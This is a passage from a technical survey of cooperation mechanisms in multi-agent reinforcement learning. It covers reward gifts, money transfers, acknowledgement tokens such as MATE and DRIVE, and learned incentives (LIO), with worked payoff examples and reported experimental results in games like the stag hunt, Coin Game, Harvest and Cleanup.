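Gifts can still affect which of several existing equilibria the learners reach. Wang and colleagues chose a stag hunt in which two hunters get 2 each, a forager gets 1 whatever the partner does, and a lone hunter gets a negative reward r, because the stag injures it. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting is the better choice when

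2q + r(1 − q) > 1, that is, when q > (1 − r)/(2 − r)

They call r = −2 low risk, r = −6 medium risk and r = −10 high risk. An agent should hunt only if the probability that its partner will hunt is above 3/4 in the low-risk game, 7/8 in the medium-risk game and 11/12 in the high-risk game. Even the low-risk threshold is as high as the one in Skyrms's version.

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a simple model to connect this threshold to the basins of attraction. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, plays its best response to that belief, and updates the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both beliefs start above the threshold, both agents hunt and their beliefs rise. If both start below it, both agents forage and their beliefs fall. If one starts above and the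 other below, the result depends on the details of the learning rule. If each belief is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, then at medium risk both start above the threshold in 1 case out of 64 and both start below it in 49 out of 64.

Peysakhovich and Lerer enlarged the good equilibrium's basin of attraction by making agents value their partners' rewards as well as their own. In two-player games, changing just one agent often helped. Wang and colleagues object that this approach requires someone with the power to change an agent's objective. Gifting avoids this requirement because the agents can stay selfish.

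### How a gift that nobody should make can help

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit as a reduction in risk. If agent 1 gives to agent 2, agent 2 loses less when it hunts alone and is more willing to try. But in their equations agent 2 receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't change the difference between the two payoffs. For learners that follow the exact gradient, as in their analysis, the effect must therefore come from the reward that the giver loses.

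In that analysis, each agent has four actions: hunting or foraging, each with or without a gift. It keeps a preference for each action and turns the four preferences into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes an action likelier the higher its preference. The gradient changes an action's preference at the rate

(probability of the action) × (its payoff − the agent's average payoff)

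Suppose the risk is medium, giving a gift reduces the giver's reward by 10, and both agents hunt 80 per cent of the time. Hunting then gives an average reward of 2(0.8) − 6(0.2) = 0.4, while foraging gives 1. Without gifts, both agents would move towards foraging, because 80 per cent is below the threshold of 7/8.

Now suppose that each agent also gives 20 per cent of the time, whichever move it makes. Leaving out gifts received, which cancel, its average payoff is 0.8(0.4) + 0.2(1) − 0.2(10) = −1.48. Hunting without a gift yields 1.88 more than this average, and the agent does it 64 per cent of the time, so its preference rises at a rate of 1.20. Foraging without a gift yields 2.48 more than average, but the agent does it only 16 per cent of the time, so its preference rises at a rate of 0.40. As the agent learns not to give, most of the probability it takes away from giving goes to the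 gift-free action it already chooses most often, which here is hunting. If both agents hunt more than 7/8 of the time by the time gifts have died out, they go on to reach the good equilibrium.

The same effect favours foraging when foraging is the more common action, but most such pairs would have ended up foraging without gifts. Gifts can benefit agents that hunt more than half the time but less than the threshold requires. Wang and colleagues calculated outcomes for gifts from 1 to 20 at all three levels of risk. Gifts always increased the share of starting points that led to hunting, and larger gifts increased it more.

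They then trained deep Q-learners that did not know the payoffs, with a gift of 10 in each case. The table gives the percentage of 1,024 runs that ended in the equilibrium with the highest total reward.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, low risk | 25.4 | 22.0 |
| Stag hunt, medium risk | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| Stag hunt, high risk | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Medium risk, three players | 7.8 | 12.1 |
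| Medium risk, four players | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| Assurance | 56.8 | 63.3 |

Assurance is a milder game in which both players get 0 if only one of them hunts, so hunting has the higher expected reward when the probability that the partner hunts is above one third.

Without gifts, the success rate in the two-player stag hunt fell from a quarter of runs to none as the risk increased. With gifts, it stayed near one fifth at every level of risk. Gifts were therefore a large improvement at high risk, but about four pairs in five still ended up foraging. Gifts seem to have done slight harm at low risk. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Gifts helped less when there were more players.

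The calculation for gradient learners does not directly explain these results, because a Q-learner estimates the value of each action separately. Gifts that an agent happened to receive while hunting may have raised its estimate for hunting and kept it trying to hunt for longer, but the experiment does not test this.

The size of the gift is also a weakness. A gift of 10 is five times the highest payoff in the game, so an agent can give it only if the rules let it go far into debt. Smaller gifts would be easier to justify, but Wang and colleagues found that gifts helped only if they grew with the risk.

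A payoff table can also understate the difficulty of hunting together. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained independent policy-gradient learners to hunt on a small grid, without gifts. Each agent earned 25 for catching the stag together or 2 for gathering a plant, but lost 1 for reaching the stag alone. With these rewards, hunting is better if the partner has more than about a 12 per cent chance of joining. Yet in three of the four versions where the stag moved at random, the agents almost always foraged and earned about 4 between them instead of 50. The payoff table omits the need to reach a moving stag at the same moment. Gifts that promote cooperation in a payoff-table game may therefore be less effective in a richer environment.

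### The prisoner's dilemma

Gifts of reward don't help in a single prisoner's dilemma. They helped in the stag hunt by moving learners across a threshold beyond which selfish learning led to the good outcome. The running game has no such threshold, because defection earns 1 more reward at every q. The reward lost by giving may disturb the learners for a while, but once they stop giving, their gradients point towards defection again.

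The payment of 1.5 in the first section made cooperation worthwhile because an agent received it only if it cooperated. Under the zero-sum rule, an agent chooses its gift at the same time as its move, before it knows what the other agent has done, so the other agent receives the gift even if it defects.

One way to tie a gift to behaviour is to give a share of one's reward instead of a fixed amount. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses this form of zero-sum gifting. Suppose that each agent in the running game gives the other a share w of whatever it earns, with 3 added to all rewards so that there is never a loss to pass on. Agent 1's cooperation costs it 1, of which it bears only 1 − w, and brings agent 2 a gain of 2, of which agent 1 receives 2w. Its gradient in p becomes

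−(1 − w) + 2w = 3w − 1

Cooperating therefore gives an agent more reward than defecting if both agents share more than a third of their rewards. But a selfish learner that could choose its own w would lower it to zero, since in a single game it gets nothing back for sharing. The 2024 method avoids this by computing each agent's share from its estimate of its relationship with the other agent, rather than letting the agent learn the share from its reward.

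Repetition offers another way to make gifts conditional. Suppose agent 2 always defects but gives agent 1 an amount x at the end of each round in which agent 1 cooperated. Agent 1 cooperates as long as the gifts arrive, and if either agent fails to do its part, both defect without gifts from then on. With x = 1.5, each agent ends up with −1.5 per round, compared with −2 under mutual defection. Agent 1 has no reason to stop. Agent 2 could keep its 1.5 once, but it would then get −2 in every later round. It does better to pay if

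−x/(1 − γ) ≥ −2γ/(1 − γ), that is, if x ≤ 2γ

For x = 1.5, the discount factor γ must be at least 3/4. Gifts can therefore be part of an equilibrium when the game is repeated, although they never are when it is played once. Learners may still not find such an equilibrium, because the giver gives up reward immediately and benefits only after the recipient has learned to respond.

### Money that is separate from reward

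*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success with payments between two independent Q-learners, but these payments worked differently from gifts. In each episode, the agents took turns for 20 steps. The agent whose turn it was could do nothing or help the other, which lowered its own reward by 1 and raised the other's by 100. After 5,000 episodes of training, neither agent ever helped, and both earned 0. This fits the argument from dominance, because a learner that cannot influence what the other does later always earns 1 more by refusing.

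In the second version, each agent started with one unit of money. Before each turn, the agent that would benefit decided whether to pay the other agent one unit for its help. Now both agents helped on all ten of their turns, and each earned 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990.

Money is separate from the rewards that the agents maximise. A zero-sum gift immediately lowers the giver's reward, whereas spending money does not, since money matters only for what it can buy later. The payment also comes with a contract. As Lu and colleagues describe the rule, an agent that has received the money must help. This moves the decision from the agent that would lose 1 to the agent that would gain 100, and a learner can easily discover that paying is worthwhile.

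Third, the money balances act as a memory. If each agent starts with 1 unit and agent B pays agent A on the first turn, A then has 2 and B has 0. B cannot buy help again until it has earned a unit by helping A. The learners without money saw only the step number and whose turn it was, so they could not return a favour even if doing so would have benefited them.

Lu and colleagues show the value of memory with a two-step example without money. Agent A can first lose 0.1 to give B a benefit of 1, and B can then give A a benefit of 9 without losing anything. If B sees only the current state, A never helps in any of the equilibria they found. If B can remember what A did, there is an equilibrium in which A helps and B helps in return. However, this is much easier to sustain than reciprocity in a prisoner's dilemma, because B loses nothing by helping A.

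The money experiment has no version with memory but no contract, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed, though the last turn gives some indication. Money received then can't buy anything, so a selfish agent that was free to keep it without helping would do so. Money earned on the turn before would then be worthless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Yet the agents helped on every turn, including the last, which only the contract can explain. The dilemma was also far easier than in the running game, because help gave the other agent 100 times what the helper gave up, compared with twice.

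## Exchanging acknowledgement tokens

Acknowledgement tokens let agents react to each other after they have moved and seen their own rewards, whereas zero-sum gifts are chosen along with the moves. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) call their protocol Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE) in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. An agent sends a token to thank its neighbours when things are going well, and each neighbour adds the token to the reward it learns from. The neighbour then answers with a token of its own, which can be a penalty.

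### How the exchange works

Each agent learns a value function V, which estimates how much discounted reward it will collect from its current situation onwards. After every step it compares what happened with that estimate:

MI(r) = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

Phan and colleagues call this quantity "monotonic improvement". If it is zero or more, the step went at least as well as the agent expected. The exchange then has three stages.

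1. An agent with MI(r) ≥ 0 sends a token of fixed size x to every neighbour, meaning every agent within communication range.
2. A neighbour whose own reward was r′ checks whether MI(r′ + x) ≥ 0, that is, whether the token makes its own step acceptable. If so it answers +x, and otherwise −x.
3. Each agent adds the largest request and the lowest response it received to its reward, and learns from the total.

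Because only the lowest response counts, one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise an agent. If agents added up the responses instead, a satisfied majority could outweigh the one agent being exploited. The rule also keeps the total adjustment between −x and +2x, however many neighbours an agent has.

Agents don't need access to each other's rewards or policy parameters, both of which basic LOLA requires. The learning algorithm stays the same, and only the reward it receives changes.

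### A token of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two untrained agents play the running game at random, and the token is worth 1. Each agent averages −1.5 per round, and past moves don't affect later rounds, so MI(r) is r + 1.5.

If both agents cooperate, each gets −1, which is better than the expected −1.5, so each sends a token. Both accept the token they receive, and each learns from a reward of −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. If only agent 1 defects, it gets 0 and sends a token, while agent 2 gets −3 and sends nothing. The token raises agent 2's reward only to −2, still below −1.5, so agent 2 replies with −1. Agent 1 then learns from −1 and agent 2 from −2. If both defect, each gets less than expected and neither sends a token.

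| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | +1, +1 | −2, −1 |
| Agent 1 defects | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Against a cooperator, defection is now worse by 2. Against a defector, both actions give −2. As long as an exploited agent rejects the token, agent 1's gradient in p is

(x − 1) + 2xq

A token slightly larger than 1 therefore makes defection worse than cooperation at every q. A token between 1/3 and 1 turns the game into a stag hunt. With x = 0.5, for example, cooperation is the better choice only if the partner cooperates more than half the time. With a token of 1/3 or less, defection remains dominant. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give the general condition for cooperation as x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3), a threshold of 1 in this game.

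These payoffs depend on what the agents expect, and expectations change, so we can't tell from the payoff table alone where MATE learners end up. Two agents used to mutual defection expect −2, so by the same rule they send each other tokens for it, and for a while each learns from a reward of 0. But agents also train their value functions on rewards that include tokens, so their expectations soon rise above −2 and they stop sending tokens. The same thing can happen to cooperators. Once they are used to +1, a reward of −1 from the game is less than they expect, and they stop sending tokens until their expectations fall again.

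### What the learners did

Phan and colleagues tested MATE with a token of 1 in the running game repeated for 150 rounds, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with six and twelve agents. They ran each method 20 times. The baselines were independent policy-gradient learners, zero-sum and replenishable-budget gifts, and Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), in which each agent trains a separate network to set its payments. They took LOLA's results from the original experiments.

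They measured efficiency as the sum of the rewards from the environment, leaving out tokens, so the tokens could not inflate the score. In Harvest they also measured equality:

1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is agent i's total reward and N is the number of agents. The measure is 1 if all agents earn the same, and 0.75 for two agents that earn 30 and 10.

In the prisoner's dilemma, MATE, LIO and LOLA reached the highest efficiency, while the independent learners, both gifting groups and a variant of MATE ended in mutual defection. In the variant, agents compared each reward with their own average so far instead of using a value function. Phan and colleagues attribute its failure to short-sightedness, but the averaging may also have contributed. One exchange of tokens lifts a cooperator's average above −1, and later rewards of −1 can never bring it back down to −1, so steady cooperators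 stop sending each other tokens.

MATE was also the most efficient method in both versions of the Coin Game, and its agents took the largest share of coins of their own colour. In Harvest with six agents, nearly all the methods did about equally well, including independent learning. With twelve agents, MATE had the highest efficiency and equality and maintained both until the end of training, whereas LIO, gifting and independent learning improved and then declined.

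The researchers then made each message fail with a set probability. In the four-agent Coin Game, cooperation fell even when only 10 per cent of messages were lost, although MATE still outperformed independent learning when 80 per cent were lost. In twelve-agent Harvest, losing up to 40 per cent of messages did little harm. When 80 per cent were lost, performance dropped sharply and equality was worse than among agents that moved at random.

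The researchers also programmed one agent to deviate from the protocol. It either ignored tokens altogether, sent no requests, or sent requests but disregarded the answers. All three deviations reduced efficiency in the four-agent Coin Game, and ignoring tokens reduced it most. The group still did better than independent learners. In Harvest, none made a noticeable difference. Agents there exchange tokens only with others in view, so a deviation affects fewer of them.

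### Choosing the size of the token

In the four-agent Coin Game, Phan and colleagues tried tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and only a token of 1 made MATE more efficient than LIO. With larger tokens, one agent often "bribed" the others to stay away while it took every coin. For example, in the running game, a token of 2 can raise an exploited cooperator's reward from −3 to −1, above the −1.5 it expects, so it accepts and the defector gets a bonus instead of a penalty. In Harvest, agents with a token of 4 could earn more by sitting idle and exchanging tokens than by picking apples.

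*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) lets the agents set the token themselves. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it as its value estimates change. The agents then agree on the average, because cooperation in the two-agent Coin Game was highest when both used the same suitable token. Each agent splits its token into random parts and sends them to different neighbours, so that the group can compute the average without revealing anyone's token. With only two agents, however, each can work out the other's token from the average. After each agreement, an agent goes on adjusting its own token in the "isolated" version and the agreed token in the "synchronised" version.

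The table gives Altmann, Winter and colleagues' results, averaged over eight runs. For the first column, they divided all rewards in the Coin Game by ten.

| Method | Own coins, two agents, small rewards | Own coins, six agents | Harvest, total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, isolated | 97% | 41% | 1,232 |
| MEDIATE, synchronised | 93% | 50% | 1,212 |
| Adjusted tokens, no agreement | 86% | 18% | 1,204 |
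| MATE, token of 1 | 69% | 39% | 1,177 |
| LIO | 69% | 17% | 1,192 |
| Budget gifts | 54% | 16% | 1,232 |
| Zero-sum gifts | 50% | 16% | 1,230 |
| Independent learning | 50% | 16% | 1,220 |

An agent that ignores colour would score about 50 per cent with two agents and 17 per cent with six. With small rewards, the fixed token was far too large, and MATE lost much of its advantage. Agreement on tokens mattered most in the six-agent game, where agents that adjusted their tokens separately did little better than chance. The Harvest column does not support the use of tokens. In the six-agent version reported there, independent learners already did well, and MATE had the lowest average of the eight methods.

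*Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) also replaces the fixed token. Its agents share their improvement signals and penalise themselves when rewards are unequal. Mizuno et al. report faster learning and better results than MATE in a four-agent environment.

### When the scale of the rewards changes

A well-chosen token can stop working during training if the rewards change. Multiplying every reward in the running game by c changes agent 1's gradient with a token of 1 to (1 − c) + 2q. The game is then a stag hunt for c between 1 and 3, and defection is dominant again from c = 3. Scaling the rewards doesn't change the underlying dilemma, since T > R > P > S still holds.

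Researchers often normalise returns, rescaling them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a short version of their paper, Altmann, Phan and colleagues explain that this does not help because the agent adds the token before normalising. Learning becomes insensitive to the overall scale, but the token is still too small relative to the other rewards.

Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE) replaces the token with a difference between rewards. An agent whose step went at least as well as expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward for the current period minus the reward it was sent. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. An agent with several neighbours adds only the lowest difference it receives and subtracts only the lowest it sends.

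Suppose agent 1 has been defecting on agent 2 throughout. Agent 1 sends 0, and agent 2, whose average is −3, replies with −3. Agent 1 then learns from a reward of 0 − 3 = −3 and agent 2 from −3 + 3 = 0, so the temptation and sucker payoffs are swapped. Mutual cooperation still yields −1 and mutual defection −2, so cooperating is better by 2 whatever the other agent does.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues prove that this swap makes cooperation dominant in any two-player prisoner's dilemma, and that it still does after any change of rewards from r to cr + b, where c is positive and the same for both agents. The constant b cancels out of the differences between rewards, and c scales those differences equally. The proof concerns incentives, and they do not claim that learners will always converge to cooperation.

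It also uses long-run averages, so a single defection after long cooperation is penalized much less than it would be under the swap alone. If agent 2 has received −1 for 99 rounds and then −3, its average is −1.02. Agent 1 therefore learns from −1.02 for that defection, compared with −1 for cooperating. The penalty becomes substantial only if agent 1 keeps defecting.

The experiments covered the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and twelve-agent Harvest, with 20 runs of 4,000 training periods each. While the rewards stayed constant, DRIVE and MATE were close. DRIVE was slightly more cooperative in the four-agent Coin Game and MATE slightly more in Harvest. The researchers then changed the rewards in four ways:

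- a steady rise to five times the original scale
- a decay to about 2 per cent of it
- a rise in steps, starting at ten times the original scale
- a fading wave that repeatedly brought the scale close to zero

The first three changes had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the wave, its cooperation dipped briefly at times but recovered. MATE withstood only the steady rise in Harvest. In all other cases its cooperation fell, sometimes below that of independent learners. The fall in the prisoner's dilemma is consistent with the gradient above, since the rewards have tripled by period 2,000 under the steady rise, and defection is dominant from the start in the stepped version. LIO held up in the four-agent Coin Game but deteriorated in the other games.

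### Tokens, gifts and bit messages compared

In January 2026, Kölle and colleagues published a comparison with quantum Q-learners that tested tokens, gifts and RIAL's learned bit messages in the same three repeated games. Tokens and gifts were worth 1. They ran each method 15 times, with 2,000 games per run and 50 rounds per game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Kölle and colleagues found mutual cooperation in over 87 per cent of rounds with MATE and in 73 to 83 per cent with the adjustable tokens from *MEDIATE*. Budget gifts produced brief spells of cooperation, but agents under the zero-sum rule soon stopped giving and defected. Tokens also did best in the stag hunt and in chicken. Bit messages had partial success only in the stag hunt, where budget gifts also had partial success. In chicken, zero-sum gifts let one agent exploit the other almost completely.

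The adjustable tokens settled at about 0.7. With the payoffs from the running example, a token of that size would turn the game into a stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates more than about 21 per cent of the time. That would be enough to get learners that start out choosing at random to cooperate, but not learners that already defect.

The ranking probably does not depend on the simulated quantum circuits, which only replaced the neural network that usually estimates Q-values. Phan and colleagues had already found with ordinary networks that tokens led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and gifts did not, though they tested nothing like the bit messages. Kölle and colleagues have no direct test because they did not run ordinary networks on these three games. They compared the two kinds of learner in Harvest, without any of the communication methods,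 and the quantum circuits did worse.

### Who has to honour the tokens

The agents in these experiments create tokens from nothing. When two MATE agents cooperate in the worked example, the game gives them −2 in total, but they learn from a total of +2. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the game fundamentally. With two agents, DRIVE creates no extra reward, since one gains exactly what the other loses. But it does create reward with one defector and two victims, because each victim adds its own compensation while the defector subtracts only the larger of the two amounts.

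The more serious difficulty is that tokens matter only to an agent that counts them as part of its reward. A rejected request lowers a defector's reward by 1 only because a programmer made the agent subtract 1. Suppose the token is worth 1.2 and agent 1 always defects, sends a token whenever agent 2 cooperates, and ignores the answers. Agent 2 counts tokens, so its reward is −1.8 when it cooperates and −2 when it defects, and it learns to cooperate. In the game itself, agent 1 then gets the full temptation payoff of 0, with nothing deducted for the tokens it sends, while agent 2 gets −3.

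Phan and colleagues' experiment with an agent that disregards answers comes close to this case, but they reported how the group fared rather than whether the deviating agent earned more. If it did, an owner who cares only about the game's rewards would have a reason to make that change to its agent.

A defector can also escape DRIVE's penalty by sending no request, and so keep its reward of 0. Altmann, Phan and colleagues reply that it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but in the two-player game the exchange adds nothing to mutual cooperation, which still gives each agent a reward of only −1. MATE does better here, because two agents that cooperate and count their tokens each learn from a reward of +1, more than the silent defector's 0. In larger groups, one truthful neighbour is enough for DRIVE to penalise a defector, but only if the defector sends requests.

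Wang and colleagues object that prosocial learning requires someone with the power to change the agents' objectives, and the same objection applies to tokens. A company that trains a whole fleet of robots can make all of them count tokens as reward. Separately owned agents would need tokens they could exchange for something of value, and someone would have to pay for it. They might also value the same event differently, in which case Phan and colleagues say they would need a way to convert between their "currencies". *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that agents may withdraw if they do not expect to gain, and that few studies have sought mechanisms that maximise welfare, leave no participant worse off and balance the budget.

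## Learning which rewards will change another learner's behaviour

A learner that treats giving rewards to others as one more action usually learns to stop giving them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) traced this to timing. Suppose agent 1 can give agent 2 a reward of 2 for a helpful act. The reward changes agent 2's behaviour only after agent 2 has learned from it, which usually takes many updates over several episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same episode. Within that episode, giving lowers agent 1's own reward and brings little or nothing in return, so agent 1 has no evidence that giving is worthwhile.

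Yang and colleagues therefore took payments out of the agent's list of actions. In their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), the giver works out how a payment will change the recipient's next update and how that will affect the giver's own reward. Researchers now use LIO mainly as a baseline for newer methods, including the acknowledgement tokens described in the previous section.

### Differentiating through the other agent's update

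A LIO agent has a policy, with parameters θ, that chooses its actions, and an incentive function, which is a separate neural network with parameters η. The incentive function takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and sets a reward for each of those agents between zero and a fixed cap. Training repeats four steps.

1. The agents play an episode, and each incentive function pays the other agents for what they do.
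2. Each recipient j updates its policy from θⱼ to θ̂ⱼ by an ordinary policy-gradient step, using its game reward plus the incentives it received.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver i adjusts ηᵢ in the direction that would have raised its own game reward Jᵢ in the second episode.

The fourth step uses the chain rule. A giver's incentive function affects its own game reward only by changing the recipients' policies, so

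∇_ηᵢ Jᵢ = Σⱼ (∇_ηᵢ θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ⱼ Jᵢ

where the sum runs over the other agents. The first factor measures how recipient j's updated policy would have differed if the incentives had been slightly different. The giver can calculate it because the recipient's update is a known formula that contains the incentives. The second factor measures how much the giver's reward changes with the recipient's policy, and the giver estimates it from the second episode. The giver also subtracts a cost αL from its objective, where L is the discounted total of the incentives it paid in the first episode and α sets how heavily they count. LOLA also differentiates through a partner's update, but it influences the partner through its moves instead of through payments.

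In a single round of the running game, suppose agent 1 gives agent 2 a reward of x_C for cooperating and x_D for defecting. Agent 2's gradient in q is then x_C − x_D − 1, so a step of size β changes q by β(x_C − x_D − 1). Agent 1 gains 2 for each unit increase in q. Without the cost term, agent 1's gradient is therefore 2β in x_C and −2β in x_D. Agent 1 raises x_C and lowers x_D until the difference exceeds 1, after which agent 2 learns to cooperate. Yang and colleagues use this argument to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation when they ignore past rounds and follow exact gradients. In 20 runs with estimated gradients and a memory of one round, the pair's joint reward came close to −2, the total for mutual cooperation.

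In its basic form, LIO needs the other agents' policy parameters. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version in which the giver estimates these parameters from the actions it observes. The giver still needs the recipient's observations and rewards, and the method assumes the recipient learns by policy gradient. Recipients are ordinary independent learners and cannot refuse an incentive.

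### The Escape Room

Yang and colleagues designed a small game, the Escape Room, to test whether agents could learn to reward others for helping them. N agents start in a room with a lever and a door. If M of them pull the lever, any other agent can leave through the door and receive a reward of 10. Pulling the lever gives a reward of −1, and so does walking to a closed door. Staying put gives 0, and an episode ends after five steps or when someone leaves.

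With two agents and one needed at the lever, the best total is 10 − 1 = 9. But the agent at the lever gets −1, compared with 0 if nobody moved. Unlike mutual cooperation in the running game, the best outcome therefore benefits both agents only if the winner passes on more than 1 of its 10. Mohamed and colleagues, who still used the game in 2026 to test agents without payments, mention that agents could also share the loss by taking turns over many episodes.

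Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the optimum of 9 with two agents, and close to 8 with three agents when two had to pull the lever. The decentralised version also solved both games, but more slowly. Plain policy-gradient learners either stayed at the start or went to the closed door, and their total reward was negative. Agents that could give rewards as ordinary actions succeeded in some runs and failed in others, which fits the diagnosis. By the end of training, LIO agents that used the door were still rewarding those at the lever and received almost no reward in return.

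### Cleanup

Cleanup is a larger test of the same division of labour. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick in an orchard, but waste builds up in a river, and apples stop growing if there is too much of it. Cleaning the river helps everyone but leaves the agent doing it less time to pick apples. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that Hughes and colleagues confirmed in 2018 that this is a social dilemma for learning agents. Groups in which everyone cooperated did better than groups in which nobody did, but when four others cooperated, an agent earned more by defecting than by joining them.

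The rules vary between studies. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version in which cleaning lowers an agent's reward by 1, and an agent can also give up 1 to inflict a penalty of 50 on another. Yang and colleagues removed such penalties and used two agents on small maps, where an agent had to walk to the river to clean it.

In five runs on each of two maps, LIO agents collected far more apples than independent learners and nearly as many as a pair trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. One LIO agent learned to clean, while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Independent learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

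Yang and colleagues tested the harvester's incentive function on scripted partners at several points in training to see which behaviour it rewarded. For the first 35,000 episodes, it mostly gave much more reward for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. By then its real partner hardly ever missed, so Yang and colleagues suggest that the network had forgotten the difference. How an incentive function rewards the partner it trained with may therefore be a poor guide to how it would reward another.

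### What the giver really pays

An incentive raises the recipient's reward by the full amount, but it does not lower the giver's game reward or the reward from which the giver's policy learns. Yang and colleagues argue in an appendix that the cost should affect only the incentive function, because that function alone determines the incentives. The cost therefore appears only in the term αL, and the weight α was 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. In the Escape Room α was 1, but the cost had its own optimiser with a tenth of the step size used for the benefit.

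LIO's incentives are thus mostly new reward, like MATE's tokens, rather than side payments in the strict sense. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* and *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* both make this point. The distinction matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, where incentives were capped at 3 although a partner's cooperation is worth only 2. A giver could therefore offer more than it would ever be willing to give up from its own reward.

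Yang and colleagues used low weights because they found that a heavier cost drove incentives to zero before either agent could learn what the incentives did. To see why in the running game, suppose agent 2 cooperates half the time and updates with a step size of 0.01. Raising the payment for cooperation by 1 increases q by 0.01, which brings agent 1 an extra 0.02 in the next episode, but the payment costs 0.5 in the current one. Agent 1 will therefore raise the payment only if α is below 0.04. The change in agent 2's policy may last for thousands of episodes, but LIO counts only the benefit in the first. Yang and colleagues suggest looking several updates ahead, which would value payments more accurately and might make it possible to charge their full cost.

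In the 2024 empathy method, gifts are zero-sum, so they do reduce the giver's own reward. An agent sets the share it gives a partner by comparing the return it expects after the partner's actual move with its average expected return over all the moves the partner could have made. A partner whose move beats that average gets a larger share. In calculations for prisoner's dilemmas with various payoffs, these agents settled on cooperating more than half the time, which is better than constant defection but well short of full cooperation.

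LIO also performed worse in most of the tests with changing rewards described earlier, which Altmann and colleagues attribute to the learned payments being tied to the original scale. The cap on incentives is a further limit in the running game. Once the payoffs have tripled, defecting brings an extra 3, so the maximum incentive of 3 can only cancel the gain.

### Exploitation through incentives

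LIO does not require the agent giving incentives to cooperate. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The ordinary learner learned to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, and their joint reward was near −3. The LIO agent's incentives made cooperation worthwhile for its partner, but the partner could not give incentives in return, so the LIO agent's own gradient still favoured defection. From the game alone, the LIO agent got about 0 and its partner about −3, whereas two defectors would have got −2 each. The incentives may have made up the partner's loss, but the LIO agent was not penalised for giving them, because α was 0.

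A similar pairing in the Escape Room shows that incentives can also stop too early. Only the LIO agent could use the door, and only the ordinary learner could pull the lever. Their combined reward approached 9, but the lever-puller's average reward stayed below 0 even with incentives included, so it would have done better by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that once early incentives had made the lever-puller likely to pull, it explored less and less and might not go back to staying put, even when the incentives no longer made up for the penalty for pulling.

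In a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) proposed a measure of this kind of loss. An agent's exploitation is how far its return, including incentives, falls below what it would have earned if every agent had been an independent learner. The measure is zero if the agent earned at least that much.

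Chelărescu lowered the reward for leaving the Escape Room from 10 to 1.1. As a baseline, independent learners learned to stay put and received 0 each. With two LIO agents, one ended up taking the whole reward at the door, while the other kept going to the lever although it no longer received anything for doing so. The total gain from cooperating was only 0.1 in this version, so a fair incentive had to fall within the narrow range between 1 and 1.1.

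Chelărescu then gave the agents an action that rejected incoming incentives, but still charged the sender for the rejected incentives. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation. Both agents stayed at the start and earned nothing.

In Cleanup, incentives raised the group's total return from about 10 to 40 but left the harvester, which paid them, worse off. The cleaner's return was about +100 and the harvester's about −60 after subtracting its payments, whereas independent learners earned about 5 each. The thesis kept LIO's default settings, under which an agent can pay a partner at most 2 per step for 50 steps. The two returns are consistent with the harvester earning about 40 from apples and paying the maximum of 100. With a cost weight of 0.0001, training put almost no pressure on the harvester's incentive function to reduce payments. When the harvester did pay less, the cleaner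 stopped cleaning.

Agents can also misuse incentives deliberately. *PIMbot* (2023) presents ways for a robot to manipulate its own policy and the incentives it exchanges, and tests them in the Escape Room and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Paying as a public good

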